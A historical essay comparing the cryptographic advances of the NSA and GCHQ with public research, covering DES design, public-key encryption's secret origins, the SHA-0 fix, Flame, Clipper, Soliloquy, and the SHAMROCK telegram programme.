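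The criterion about three neighbours is the most telling. Coppersmith wrote that his team had reduced the best chance of a difference vanishing through three neighbouring S-boxes to 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32. That is 1 in 234, the probability of the pattern that Biham and Shamir had found to be their best route into the full cipher. The rules about spreading might have come from a general wish for thorough scrambling, but it is hard to see why anyone would minimise this product except to defeat this attack. The criterion also explains why the order of the S-boxes matters so much. In one of the orders that the academics tried, the chance for three neighbouring S-boxes was about 1 in 73.

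Outsiders had found several of the rules by studying the S-boxes before Coppersmith wrote, which is evidence that he didn't simply choose criteria to match the academics' published results. He credited a 1976 report by Hellman, Diffie and five colleagues with discovering some of the rules. Levy's *Crypto*, a history based on a decade of interviews, quotes the same report as describing a "suspicious structure" in the S-boxes, possibly the result of a deliberate trap door. That was a reasonable guess, because the outsiders could see that somebody had arranged the numbers with care but didn't know of the attack that would have explained it.

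Coppersmith wrote that differential cryptanalysis was kept secret because it could be used against many ciphers, and revealing it would weaken the advantage the United States had over other countries in cryptography. Later attacks on other ciphers make this believable. The Japanese telephone company NTT had published a cipher called FEAL, which its designers described as better than DES in several respects. Biham and Shamir broke the eight-round version with about 128 chosen messages. They also broke the sixteen-round version of Khafre, a cipher designed by Ralph Merkle, with about 1,500 encryptions in roughly an hour on a personal computer. In the late 1980s, capable designers who did not know the 1974 technique were still publishing ciphers that a codebreaker who knew it could have broken with little effort.

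Other researchers were also discovering differential cryptanalysis by then. According to Coppersmith, Bert den Boer's 1988 attack on four-round FEAL contained some of the ideas, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on the same cipher. Even without Biham and Shamir, the public would probably have had it within a few years. IBM knew of the method in 1974, sixteen years before it was published.

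### Who knew it first

Those sixteen years were the lead IBM's DES team had over the universities. It is less clear how far the NSA was ahead of IBM, because Coppersmith didn't say whether the agency already knew the attack when it discussed secrecy with his team or learned it from them.

According to Levy, the NSA already knew of the attack that IBM's researchers discovered. An NSA manager had offered IBM's Tuchman a bargain: the agency's codebreakers would test the cipher, and in return IBM would accept controls on how it developed and sold the product. IBM staff presented their work to NSA staff at briefings. The rules barred the NSA staff from technical discussion, and they met afterwards to decide whether IBM had come across anything sensitive. During 1974, IBM's researchers found that what they called the "T attack" could break their cipher under some conditions, and they redesigned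 the S-boxes to stop it. This alarmed the NSA, which told IBM to treat the work as classified. Tuchman recalled that his team stamped and numbered its documents and locked them in safes.

Several pieces of evidence support the claim that IBM found the attack on its own. IBM had its own name for the attack, and Tuchman credited IBM's researchers in his email to Konheim. IBM also evidently learned something important between designing LUCIFER and designing DES, which grew out of it. LUCIFER was highly vulnerable to the attack. Biham and Shamir needed only 24 pairs of encrypted messages to break an eight-round version of it, compared with about 16,000 chosen messages for DES reduced to eight rounds.

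The evidence that the NSA knew beforehand is thinner. Levy wrote that the attack was "apparently" well known inside the agency and that the agency had "presumably" been using it on foreign ciphers, but he named no source for either statement. The strict secrecy that followed doesn't prove the NSA already knew, since an agency that had just learned of a powerful new attack from a private company would also have wanted to keep it secret. The fuller copy of Johnson's internal history is better evidence, because it describes NSA staff working to strengthen the S-boxes, which they could hardly have done without understanding what threatened them. But it gives no date for when they learned of this attack. The NSA probably did know first, though it is unclear by how long.

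If that is right, about ten IBM developers and a few consultants caught up with the NSA on one of its classified methods within a few years of starting serious work, then helped keep it secret. This left out universities, and companies such as NTT that had no such arrangement with the agency. Konheim told Levy that Howard Rosenblum, the NSA deputy director who had brought Tuchman in, said to him about DES, "You did too good a job." Konheim did not take it as a compliment. The remark is consistent with IBM having supplied most of the design's strength, though Konheim was not a neutral witness on that point.

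### The attack that DES was not built to resist

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, introduced linear cryptanalysis. It exploits S-boxes that behave a little too much like simple sums, and it needs no pairs of messages. The attacker adds up some of the bits going into an S-box and some of the bits coming out, and notes whether each total is odd or even. In an ideal S-box the two answers would match for 32 of the 64 possible inputs. In the fifth S-box of DES, they match for only 12 when the second input bit is compared with the total of all four output bits. By linking such biases from round to round, the attacker gets a relation between bits of the message, the encrypted text and the key that is true slightly more or less than half the time. Each message then provides weak evidence about the key, and with enough messages the evidence becomes conclusive.

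Coppersmith rated this attack above the differential one because it needs about 10^14 characters of text instead of 10^15, and because the attacker only has to know the messages, not choose them. He still thought the attack was much harder in practice than trying every key.

DES has some protection against linear cryptanalysis, because its designers nearly achieved their aim of keeping each individual output bit far from a linear function of the input. Coppersmith gave a stronger version of this rule that covers every combination of output bits, and wrote that, as far as he recalled, it was not among the design criteria. The single-bit rule did not cover the bias in the fifth S-box, which involves all four output bits at once. He thought the stronger rule would have made DES more resistant, and he advised future designers to use it.

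The NSA may not have known about linear cryptanalysis in the mid-1970s. The agency had told the government that it knew of no statistical or mathematical weakness in DES, and Johnson described its staff as trying to strengthen the cipher against everything except brute force. If they had known of the attack, they could have suggested a rule about combinations of output bits without making the chip any bigger.

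The agency may instead have known of the attack and left the design alone. Telling IBM to check combinations of output bits would have hinted at a second secret method to a company that had already found one itself. The warning would also have added little security, since with a 56-bit key an attacker would do better to search for the key than to collect 10^14 characters of text. If the agency did not count such an impractical attack as a weakness, it could even have given its assurance about weaknesses honestly.

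Which explanation is more likely depends on how the NSA worked with IBM. If NSA staff worked on the S-boxes with IBM, as Johnson wrote, then the gap in DES's protection is fair evidence that they didn't know of the attack. If they sat through briefings and kept their thoughts to themselves, as Levy described, then the S-boxes reflect only what IBM knew. In that case, the fact that IBM protected DES well against an attack it had found and only partly against one it apparently had not is almost no evidence of what the NSA knew. It seems slightly more likely that the NSA didn't know, because Johnson had access to the agency's own files.

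Some attacks may also have stayed secret. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known. He declined to answer and repeated his belief that the cipher was still sound.

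## Where else were the agencies ahead, and where were they not?

The agencies' longest lead on record was in differential cryptanalysis, but they had others. British government mathematicians had the main ideas of public-key encryption before any university did, and the NSA fixed a weakness in a public hash function years before anyone published an attack on it. In other cases the agencies were level with outsiders, or made mistakes that outsiders found.

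### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

In the 1960s the British armed forces struggled to deliver secret keys to all the units that needed them. James Ellis worked at the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that protects the government's own communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that everyone, himself included, thought two people could not communicate securely unless they already shared a secret. If the recipient knows nothing that the eavesdropper doesn't, the eavesdropper can do whatever the recipient can.

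Ellis changed his mind after finding a wartime Bell Telephone report describing an odd way to protect a phone call. The recipient plays noise down the line while the other person talks. An eavesdropper hears speech masked by noise, but the recipient knows the noise he added and can subtract it. The system was impractical, but it needed no shared secret, because the recipient took part in the scrambling. One night in bed, he asked himself whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within a few minutes he had a proof that it could.

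Ellis set out the proof in January 1970 in a report marked Secret, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. It uses three enormous tables. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the entry to the sender. The sender looks up that entry together with the message in the second table and sends back the result. The recipient looks up this result together with the original random number in the third table, which gives the message. If the first two tables are large and jumbled enough, an eavesdropper can't work backwards from the two transmissions, even with copies of all three tables. Nobody could build tables that size, so Ellis claimed only that a solution existed in theory. He considered his number theory weak and left the practical version to colleagues.

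### Cocks's scheme and RSA

Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973. His paper, *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, replaced the tables with the multiplication of two prime numbers. The scheme also works with small numbers, but then it isn't secure.

Suppose the recipient picks the primes 7 and 11, multiplies them and sends the result, 77, to the sender. To encrypt the number 30, the sender raises it to the power 77 and divides by 77. The remainder, 46, is the encrypted message.

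To decode it, the recipient needs two helper numbers, which only someone who knows the primes can work out:

- The first, multiplied by 7, must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 10 (one less than 11). It is 3, because 3 × 7 = 21.
- The second, multiplied by 11, must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 (one less than 7). It is 5, because 5 × 11 = 55.

The recipient raises 46 to the power 3 and divides by 11, which leaves a remainder of 8, then raises 46 to the power 5 and divides by 7, which leaves 2. The only whole number below 77 that leaves both remainders is 30.

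Cocks required that neither prime divide one less than the other. The primes 5 and 11 would fail, because 5 divides 10 and so no multiple of 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10. He estimated that an eavesdropper's work would grow roughly as the fourth root of the public number, which is about 10^50 steps for a 200-digit number. The work of the sender and recipient grows only as the square or cube of the number of digits. Mathematicians have since found much faster ways to factor, so modern users need longer numbers than his estimate implies.

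Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described their own scheme, now called RSA, in a memo of April 1977. In it, the recipient publishes the product of the primes and a second number, which the sender uses as the power. With the same primes and a published power of 7, the message 30 becomes 2. The recipient turns 2 back into 30 by raising it to the power 43, chosen because 7 × 43 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 60, which is 6 × 10.

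Cocks's scheme is RSA with the published power set equal to the product of the primes, so Ellis called the differences superficial. In RSA the published power can be small, which makes encryption quick, and both sides perform the same operation, which simplifies the equipment. Decryption in Cocks's version takes less computing because the recipient works with the two primes separately, a shortcut RSA users later adopted. The MIT memo's title also included digital signatures, which reverse the roles of the keys so that only the holder of the secret key can sign and anyone can check the signature. Neither Cocks's note nor Ellis's history mentions signatures.

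A couple of months after Cocks, Malcolm Williamson brought Ellis another method, which he described in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). It works like a box with room for two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second lock and posts it back, the sender removes the first lock and posts it again, and the recipient removes the second and opens the box. Each lock stands for raising the message to a power, and the two people can apply and undo these powers in any order. Delivering one message takes three transmissions.

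His next idea was simpler. Both people know a small number and a large one, say 3 and 17. One secretly picks 7, raises 3 to that power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 11. The other secretly picks 5, does the same and sends the remainder, which is also 5. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret number and divides by 17, and both get a remainder of 10. They can use 10 as a key, although neither sent it. Diffie and Hellman published the same method in November 1976, and it now bears their names.

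Williamson wrote this method up in August 1976, so his documented lead was three months. According to Ellis, Williamson had thought of it much earlier, but no document shows when.

### Are the dates genuine?

GCHQ revealed all this in December 1997, less than a month after Ellis died, by posting the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted the claim to parallel invention. But Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, questioned whether the claims were true, according to a note on a copy of *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*. His suspicion was reasonable, since GCHQ itself had supplied the papers and their dates.

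The dates are probably right, however. The papers read like real working notes. A forger who wanted credit for RSA would probably have copied it instead of inventing a slightly clumsier version, and would not have dated the key-exchange paper only three months before the American one. Ellis also admitted that GCHQ had not anticipated the knapsack ciphers, another early family of public-key ciphers, introduced by Ralph Merkle and Hellman. Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, adds a little outside support. When the Ellis paper appeared, he told a mailing list that he had occasionally heard people from the intelligence world use the phrase "non-secret encryption".

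### Why GCHQ made little use of it

GCHQ did surprisingly little with the solution to Ellis's problem, the burden of moving keys around, even though the problem had not gone away. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, the agency was reportedly unsure that the method was foolproof. Williamson's second paper, *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), supports this. He admitted to being in "an embarrassing position" because he had come to doubt the whole theory since writing his first paper. He had no proof that the method was secure, which worried him even though he knew the same was true of ordinary ciphers.

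The method was also slow. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to agree 1,600 bits of key, but he thought special hardware could easily reach the speed of a telegraph line. He concluded that the equipment was feasible and the theory needed more work, so the computing demands alone probably didn't stop GCHQ from using the method.

Secrecy made the doubts harder to settle, because only people with clearance could try to break the method. Williamson asked colleagues to look for a flaw that he suspected but couldn't find. He also regretted that he lacked the background to understand some recent papers, all from the open literature, on how hard certain calculations must be. After 1977 any mathematician could attack RSA, and its survival gave users a reason for confidence that GCHQ could not have had in 1973. The agency may also have felt less need for public-key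 encryption, which is most valuable to strangers, such as a shop and a new customer. Its users belonged to organisations that already had couriers and lists of who should hold which key.

GCHQ's lead in knowledge gave it little practical advantage. It had the idea of public-key cryptography about six years before Diffie and Hellman, but outsiders made it widely useful.

### The line the NSA added to SHA

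The NSA designed a hash function for public use called the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which NIST issued as a federal standard in May 1993. It turns a message into a 160-bit hash. An attacker who hashes random messages needs about 2^80 of them to find two with the same hash, called a collision. The number is that low because each new hash can match any earlier one. The same effect gives a group of 23 people an even chance of including a shared birthday.

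In April 1994 NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a "minor flaw" in their own formula. NIST said the standard was less secure than they had thought but still extremely reliable, and did not describe the flaw. NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) proposed correcting it by shifting certain 32-bit words one place to the left. According to *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994), this added exactly one line of assembly language. The corrected version, SHA-1, took effect in October 1995. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180-1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995) gave improved security as the only reason for the revision.

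In 1998, *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, by Chabaud and Joux, showed outsiders why the change to SHA mattered. SHA-0 is the name researchers gave to the original version. Chabaud and Joux both worked at a French defence electronics centre, so they were in government, though not at the NSA.

SHA expands a block of sixteen words to eighty, then mixes them one at a time into a running value. In the original version, each new word is a combination of four earlier ones, and each of its bits depends only on the bits in the same position in those four. Chabaud and Joux change one bit in one of the eighty words, then change a few bits in the next five so that the running value returns to what it would have been. A collision combines many of these six-step corrections. However, the attacker controls only the first sixteen words, so the pattern of changes has to follow the expansion rule through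 all eighty.

The original SHA makes such patterns easy to find. Its 32 bit positions never mix, so an attacker can study a single position, which has only 65,536 possible patterns, and check them all by computer. Chabaud and Joux found that 128 of them met the basic conditions. They estimated that their attack would find a collision in about 2^61 steps, half a million times fewer than 2^80. The NSA's shift mixes neighbouring positions, and on SHA-1 the same method is no faster than random search.

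The one-line change therefore removes exactly what this attack needs. The NSA could have had a different attack in mind, but it had already said it had found a flaw, and Chabaud and Joux mentioned a report that the agency could produce collisions faster than random search. By this measure the NSA was just over four years ahead, or about three if one counts a similar attack that Xiaoyun Wang of Shandong University found in 1997.

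The NSA had also published a flawed design, SHA-0, and took about a year to notice the flaw. Outsiders' attacks soon went well beyond what it had corrected. In August 2004 Joux announced an actual SHA-0 collision, which had taken about 80,000 hours of computer time. Wang, Yu and Yin, in *Efficient Collision Search Attacks on SHA-0*, then reduced the work to at most 2^39 steps. NIST (2004) responded to that summer's results by saying that SHA-1 was still secure. Six months later a team announced a way to break SHA-1 as well, which led to NIST's *Submissions Requested for Crypto Hash Workshop* (2005).

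The NSA probably did not foresee this in 1995. US defence authorities had approved the standard for signing some classified data, and they are unlikely to have done so if the agency knew a practical way to forge the signatures. The approval is suggestive but not conclusive, because a secret attack that was only theoretical in 1995 might not have worried them.

### Codebreaking in the field: Colossus and Flame

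An agency's signals intelligence skills can stay hidden for a long time because targets rarely discover them and the agency has no need to publish them.

During the Second World War the German high command encrypted important teleprinter messages with a Lorenz cipher machine that the British called Tunny. The machine's twelve wheels produced a stream of seemingly random characters and added it to the text. In August 1941 a German operator sent nearly the same long message twice with the same settings. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park used that mistake to recover part of the stream, and William Tutte deduced the structure of the machine, which nobody in Britain had seen.

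For each message, the codebreakers still had to find the wheels' starting positions. Two of the wheels had 41 and 31 positions, giving 1,271 combinations. For each combination, they could remove the effect of those two wheels and count how often a certain pattern appeared in what was left. The correct combination gave a slightly higher count. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, built an electronic machine called Colossus to do the counting. It began work at Bletchley Park in February 1944, read punched tape at 5,000 characters a second, and had nine successors by the end of the war.

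The British government released the first photographs of Colossus in 1975 and a detailed report on the Tunny work in 2000. Until then, most histories of computing gave the most prominence to ENIAC, an American electronic computer that the US Army unveiled in February 1946. Britain kept Colossus secret for 31 years but was only two years ahead of ENIAC, and ENIAC's builders were only loosely outsiders, since the US Army paid for the project. People elsewhere had the same components and good reasons to build fast calculating machines.

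Flame, a piece of spying software, is a much more recent case, and its victims exposed it. Security researchers and Iran's computer emergency team announced its discovery in May 2012. It had infected computers mainly in the Middle East, and it could record keystrokes, Skype calls and sound from the microphone. It spread disguised as a Windows update, with a digital signature that appeared to come from Microsoft.

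The forgery depended on MD5, a hash function that Rivest designed in 1991. Microsoft's system signed the MD5 hash of a certificate (a document that confirms who holds a key). If a harmless certificate and a dangerous one have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid on the other. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with two different texts and calculates filler to add to each so that their hashes match.

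Marc Stevens, of CWI, a mathematics institute in Amsterdam, helped invent that attack in 2007. In 2008 his team used it to forge a certificate authority. They published their program in June 2009, believing that Microsoft and others had stopped accepting new MD5 signatures. Microsoft had overlooked a licensing service that still used MD5, and Flame's makers apparently carried out their forgery there in February 2010. The service also gave ordinary customers the power to sign code, so an attacker didn't need a collision to target older versions of Windows.

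Stevens first assumed that Flame's makers had used his program. Only one of their two certificates had turned up, but he had written forensic software that could reconstruct the colliding part of the other. The reconstruction showed an unpublished variant of the collision attack. He called the work world-class and suggested that its development might have begun before June 2009.

A closer study made the achievement look smaller. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, estimated that the attack took about 2^49.3 steps, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. That is roughly 27 times the 2^44.55 steps the public attack needed. They saw clear expertise but "no indications at all of superior techniques". An anonymous reviewer of their paper added that a plain search with no clever mathematics would have taken about 2^64.85 steps.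 Flame's makers would not have needed to develop a variant if they could have run that search, so their computing power was probably limited too.

Flame shows that its makers could match academic research, but not that they were ahead of it. An agency with a better technique might have held it back. Network Computing reported that Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at the University of Pennsylvania, thought intelligence agencies would be very reluctant to risk a new technique in malware. Fillinger and Stevens found that explanation unconvincing, since nobody knew at the time that forensic software could recover such an attack, and anyone worried about revealing secrets could have used the free public program. Unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* that Flame was a joint American and Israeli project, but neither government has confirmed it.

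### Where the agencies were not ahead

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It would encrypt telephone calls, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that officials with legal authority could listen. Its cipher, Skipjack, was a classified NSA design with an 80-bit key. Because the public could not examine the cipher, the government invited five outside experts, including Walter Tuchman of the DES project, to review it, and they found no weakness.

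In June 1998 the NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher, and Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found an attack that was faster than brute force on 31 of its 32 rounds. They looked for differences that could never occur inside the cipher and ruled out every key that would have produced one. Nobody has published an attack on all 32 rounds that is faster than trying every key. It is hard to say whether the one-round safety margin reflects exact knowledge of the cipher's strength or good luck. Either way, a design that NSA staff had produced in secret survived attack by people who knew more than the public had known when the NSA designed it.

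The part of Clipper that gave the government its access did much worse. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the call's key, and a checksum that the receiving chip used to check the field. The receiving chip refused to work without a valid field. The serial number took 32 bits and the encrypted key 80, which left 16 for the checksum. In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, pointed out that a random field would pass the check one time in 65,536. Each attempt took about 38 thousandths of a second on a prototype card, so a user could expect to find a false field in about 42 minutes and then use Skipjack without giving the government a copy of the key it could recover. That was too slow for an ordinary phone call, but not for encrypted files or email. The flaw was a mistake in a system that was open about its back door,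 unlike the deliberate weakening of standards.

Britain had a similar experience. In March 1996 CESG issued a design for protecting government email, and *The GCHQ Protocol and its Problems* described difficulties with compromised keys and with the labels that mark how secret a message is. Protocols like these have to work across many organisations, even when some users want to get round the rules. The agencies had more practice building ciphers for soldiers and diplomats who followed orders, which may be why outsiders found mistakes so quickly.

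GCHQ itself found the flaw in Soliloquy. CESG researchers designed this cipher in 2007, hoping it would resist quantum computers. It uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The private key is one point close to the centre of the grid, from which a user can generate all the others, and the public key describes the same grid without revealing that point. The grid's special symmetry kept the keys small and the cipher fast.

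The symmetry also made the cipher breakable. Many points generate the same grid, and a quantum computer could find one of them, though probably one very far from the centre. The generating points are related by multiplication, which logarithms turn into addition. An attacker can then find the short private key by rounding to the nearest point of a second grid, which is easy to work with. CESG developed this attack between 2010 and 2013, dropped the cipher, and published a paper explaining why in October 2014.

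Academics were level with the agencies or close behind. Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren published a scheme with the same kind of key in 2010, and Daniel Bernstein sketched a related attack in February 2014, eight months before CESG's paper. CESG gave few details to support the step that finds the short key, and four academics, including Ronald Cramer of CWI, supplied a proof in 2016. GCHQ had spent several years on a cipher that did not work, as academic groups often do.

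### How long the leads lasted

The table measures each lead from the earliest date at which the evidence puts the result in secret hands to its first open appearance.

| Result | Secret | Open | Lead | Public learned of the secret work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, compared with ENIAC | 1944 | 1946 | 2 years | 1975 |
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
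| Cocks's scheme, compared with RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years | 1997 |
| Williamson's key exchange | August 1976, perhaps earlier | November 1976 | 3 months on paper | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, at IBM | 1990 | 16 years | by 1994 |
| Flaw in SHA | April 1994 at the latest | 1998 | 4 years | 1994, without details |
| Soliloquy's type of cipher | 2007 | 2010 | 3 years | 2014 |
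| Attack on Soliloquy | 2013 at the latest | 2014 | about 1 year | 2014 |
| Flame's MD5 attack | February 2010 at the latest | June 2009 | none shown | 2012 |

The median lead was three years. Differential cryptanalysis, which people usually cite as proof of how far ahead the agencies were, was far from typical.

The longest leads may still be secret. Ellis wrote that cryptographers like him could normally reveal a secret only once "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". Agencies also have motives for what they release. GCHQ presented the 1997 papers as part of a government drive for openness. In March 2016 its director, Robert Hannigan, published Ellis's original 1970 reports to accompany a speech at MIT about access to encrypted messages. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* suggested that he may have wanted to reaffirm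 the agency's credentials. Baker (2016), in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*, asked when the NSA would declassify the rest of the work of Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory.

The table is probably missing failures too. An agency that designs a bad cipher for its own use can quietly replace it, and Soliloquy is unusual in that GCHQ chose to explain what went wrong. Outsiders found the flaws in Clipper and in the British email design because the agencies wanted the public or other organisations to adopt these systems and so had to show how they worked. The table therefore omits advantages the agencies still hold, which would make them look better, and mistakes they kept secret, which would make them look worse, and there is no way to tell which omission matters more.

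The cases where the agencies had least control over what became public are a better guide to how far ahead they were. Flame, whose makers didn't choose to have their certificate examined, shows no lead. The NSA couldn't correct a public standard without publishing the correction, and that case shows a lead of about four years. On this evidence, an agency in recent decades might have been a few years ahead on a particular problem, but nothing in the record supports a general lead of ten or twenty years.

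The leads in the table also get shorter after the 1970s, as one would expect once universities and companies took up the subject. But the same pattern would appear if the agencies' lead had not changed, because a result that an agency reached in 2012 and outsiders have not yet found would still be secret, and so missing from the table.

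## Why were the agencies ahead, and how did others catch up?

Until about 1970, almost the only way to break codes for a living in the United States was to work for the government. That explains much of the agencies' lead. They also had better computers, foreign messages to practise on and free use of everything outsiders published. Outsiders caught up as these advantages weakened, though some advantages weakened much more than others.

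### Almost the only employer

Johnson attributed the monopoly to money. Amateurs such as Edgar Allan Poe had dabbled in ciphers, he wrote, but only governments had the resources for serious work. During the Second World War, the Army and Navy gathered most of the American experts into their codebreaking centres, and the NSA inherited them.

The NSA also kept the people it hired. According to Johnson, its staff in the early 1970s left at about a third of the average rate for federal employees. Their skills were of little use to other agencies, and a closed personnel system made it hard for them to move out or for others to move in. Those who did leave were still bound by secrecy, which made it harder for IBM to find help with DES. Arne Beurling would not talk, and James Simons, one of the two consultants IBM did find, had learned codebreaking at an institute that worked for the NSA.

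The agency's size was also secret. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*, which reported on an inquiry in 1975 and 1976, could give only unofficial estimates of the agency's staff. Better figures came from Johnson's history, once it was declassified, and from a secret budget that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked to the *Washington Post* in 2013. Help Net Security's *Detailed US intelligence community's $52.6 billion budget leaked* gave the staff figure from that budget, and MPR News' *Secret budget cited 4,000 NSA leaks* (2013) mentioned an earlier, slightly higher figure.

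| Date | Who the figure covers | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | NSA alone | 19,290 | Johnson |
| 1970 | NSA and the armed services' codebreaking units | about 89,000 | Johnson |
| Mid-1970s | The same, as outsiders estimated it | over 120,000 | Committee on Government Operations |
| 1979 | NSA alone | 16,542 | Johnson |
| About 1980 | NSA and the armed services' units | about 50,000 | Johnson |
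| 2013 | NSA and the armed services' units | about 35,000 | Help Net Security |
| 2013 | NSA's classified workforce | nearly 40,000 | MPR News |

The outside estimate of the 1970s was far too high and did not reflect a steep decline in staff. Almost 36,000 of the 39,000 jobs lost in that decade were military, and the number of listening posts fell from 91 to 51. The NSA itself shrank by only 14 percent, so the cuts fell mainly on the people who collected messages. These figures do not show how many cryptanalysts there were, but they were probably a small minority throughout.

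Budgets are harder to trace, because the censors cut the amounts from Johnson's history. According to TheBlaze's *Revealed* (2013), the leaked budget for 2013 included $10.8 billion for the NSA, about a fifth of the $52.6 billion that the United States planned to spend on its national intelligence programme. Outsiders' estimates had improved by then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* pointed to an estimate of about $10 billion published in the press two months earlier. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the university research in mathematics and computing, had about $7 billion that year for all the sciences it covers. However, the NSA spends most of its money on collecting and processing communications, and only part of it on mathematics.

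### Machines built for one customer

The agencies began buying computers when there was hardly a market for them. The NSA's history of its computers starts with ATLAS, which the engineering company ERA built for the US Navy in 1950. It had 2,700 vacuum tubes and cost nearly $1 million. One of its main tasks was searching VENONA, a collection of Soviet spies' messages from the Second World War, for places where the same text had gone out under two different encryptions. Comparing the two can expose the key.

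By the mid-1950s, listening posts around the world were sending the NSA 37 tons of intercepted material a month. The agency spent more than $3 million on NOMAD, a machine to sort it, but the machine failed. In the late 1950s a study under the former president Herbert Hoover called for an attack on Soviet ciphers on the scale of the atomic bomb project, and President Eisenhower approved LIGHTNING, a programme to develop much faster circuits.

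HARVEST, which IBM built for the agency at about the same time, was a mixed success. Its tape system, TRACTOR, was the first to fetch and store tapes fully automatically. But the machine cost more than planned, ran more slowly than promised and was very hard to use. Two of the agency's senior computer experts had opposed it from the start, arguing that the technology wasn't ready. The agency still used HARVEST from 1962 to 1976. By 1968 the NSA had more than 100 computers covering five acres, which according to its history was the largest collection of advanced computers in the United States and probably the world.

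According to the same history, the NSA bought the first Cray-1, the best-known early supercomputer, in 1976. Most accounts place the first one at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, so the agency may have been just one of the earliest buyers. The history is more specific in claiming that the agency received the first Cray X-MP, a later model, in 1983. An upgraded version ran until 1993 at 420 million operations a second.

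Even at that speed, trying all 2^56 DES keys would have taken more than five years if the machine could have tested one key with every operation, and a real test needs hundreds of operations. An agency that wanted to find DES keys by brute force would have needed chips made for the purpose, like those Hellman described in 1975. In the early 1990s the NSA paid $25 million for a parallel computer, the CM-5, which made 65 billion calculations a second. The key-search machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998 tested 90 billion *keys* a second for a hundredth of the price. By then a small charity could buy custom chips, so the agency's remaining advantage on this kind of problem was that it could afford more of them.

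### Messages to practise on

University cryptanalysts mostly attack published ciphers, whereas agency codebreakers also had real messages, sent by operators who cut corners, reused keys and began every report in the same way. Bletchley Park's break into Tunny began with such a mistake. Agencies both made and broke ciphers, and each job helped the other. Boak (1981) recalled in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, written for internal use, that the NSA used to assume hostile codebreakers were at least as good as its own and judged American ciphers against that standard.

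The supply of messages could decide whether an agency survived. After the First World War, Herbert Yardley ran a small American codebreaking office in New York, later known as the Black Chamber, on about $100,000 a year. He boasted that between 1919 and 1929 it solved more than 45,000 coded telegrams and broke the codes of about twenty countries, including Britain, France and Japan. He told his publisher in a letter that the presidents of the two main American telegraph companies had agreed to supply copies of the telegrams.

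Secretary of State Henry Stimson closed the office in 1929 because he thought its work shameful. According to an Army history, the office also declined because nobody ever found a satisfactory way to get enough messages. The Committee on Government Operations thought Stimson's objections were decisive, since in Yardley's account the companies cooperated to the end. Both explanations could be true, because the companies could have cooperated and still supplied too few messages. Skill at codebreaking was of little use without copies of the telegrams.

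### SHAMROCK

During the war, censors gave the Army the telegrams it wanted, but that supply was about to end with the war. On 18 August 1945, two Army representatives went to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep providing telegrams. According to *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the Senate committee's account, ITT refused outright. Western Union agreed, unless the Attorney General ruled that the arrangement was illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT agreed on the same condition, and RCA was also willing.

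The companies' lawyers all advised against it. The executives were afraid of breaking communications law and of being exposed by their own employees' union. They wanted the Attorney General to promise them protection, but the committee found no proof that he ever did, and the programme began within weeks anyway. In 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, though he warned that he could not bind his successors. An attempt to change the law in 1948 was dropped because the government did not want the matter debated on the Senate floor. As far as the committee could tell, nobody asked for reassurance after 1949.

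The companies took no payment and never asked what the agency did with the messages. The arrangement lasted partly because so few people knew about it. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes a courier who arrived at Western Union at about four each morning to collect microfilm. In 1968 a manager there came across the microfilm machine and asked what it was for, and the courier said he didn't know.

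At first, Army and then NSA staff sorted the telegrams by hand, and the volume made it hard to select them by content. When RCA moved to magnetic tape in the early 1960s, the NSA copied the tapes and could then search them by computer for any name on its lists, including the names of American citizens. Couriers carried the tapes to Maryland and back every day until 1966, when the CIA rented a Manhattan office, disguised as a television tape business, where the NSA could copy them.

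The NSA ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, saying that it was no longer a valuable source and that the risk of exposure had grown. The programme had given the agency thirty years of messages that no university or company could study. The agency still had to break the embassies' coded telegrams, so it needed skill as well as access.

### From favours to orders

In 1978 Congress passed a law requiring the government to get a secret court's approval for much of its intelligence surveillance inside the United States. Later programmes relied on this system, and a company that received an order had to comply or fight it in court.

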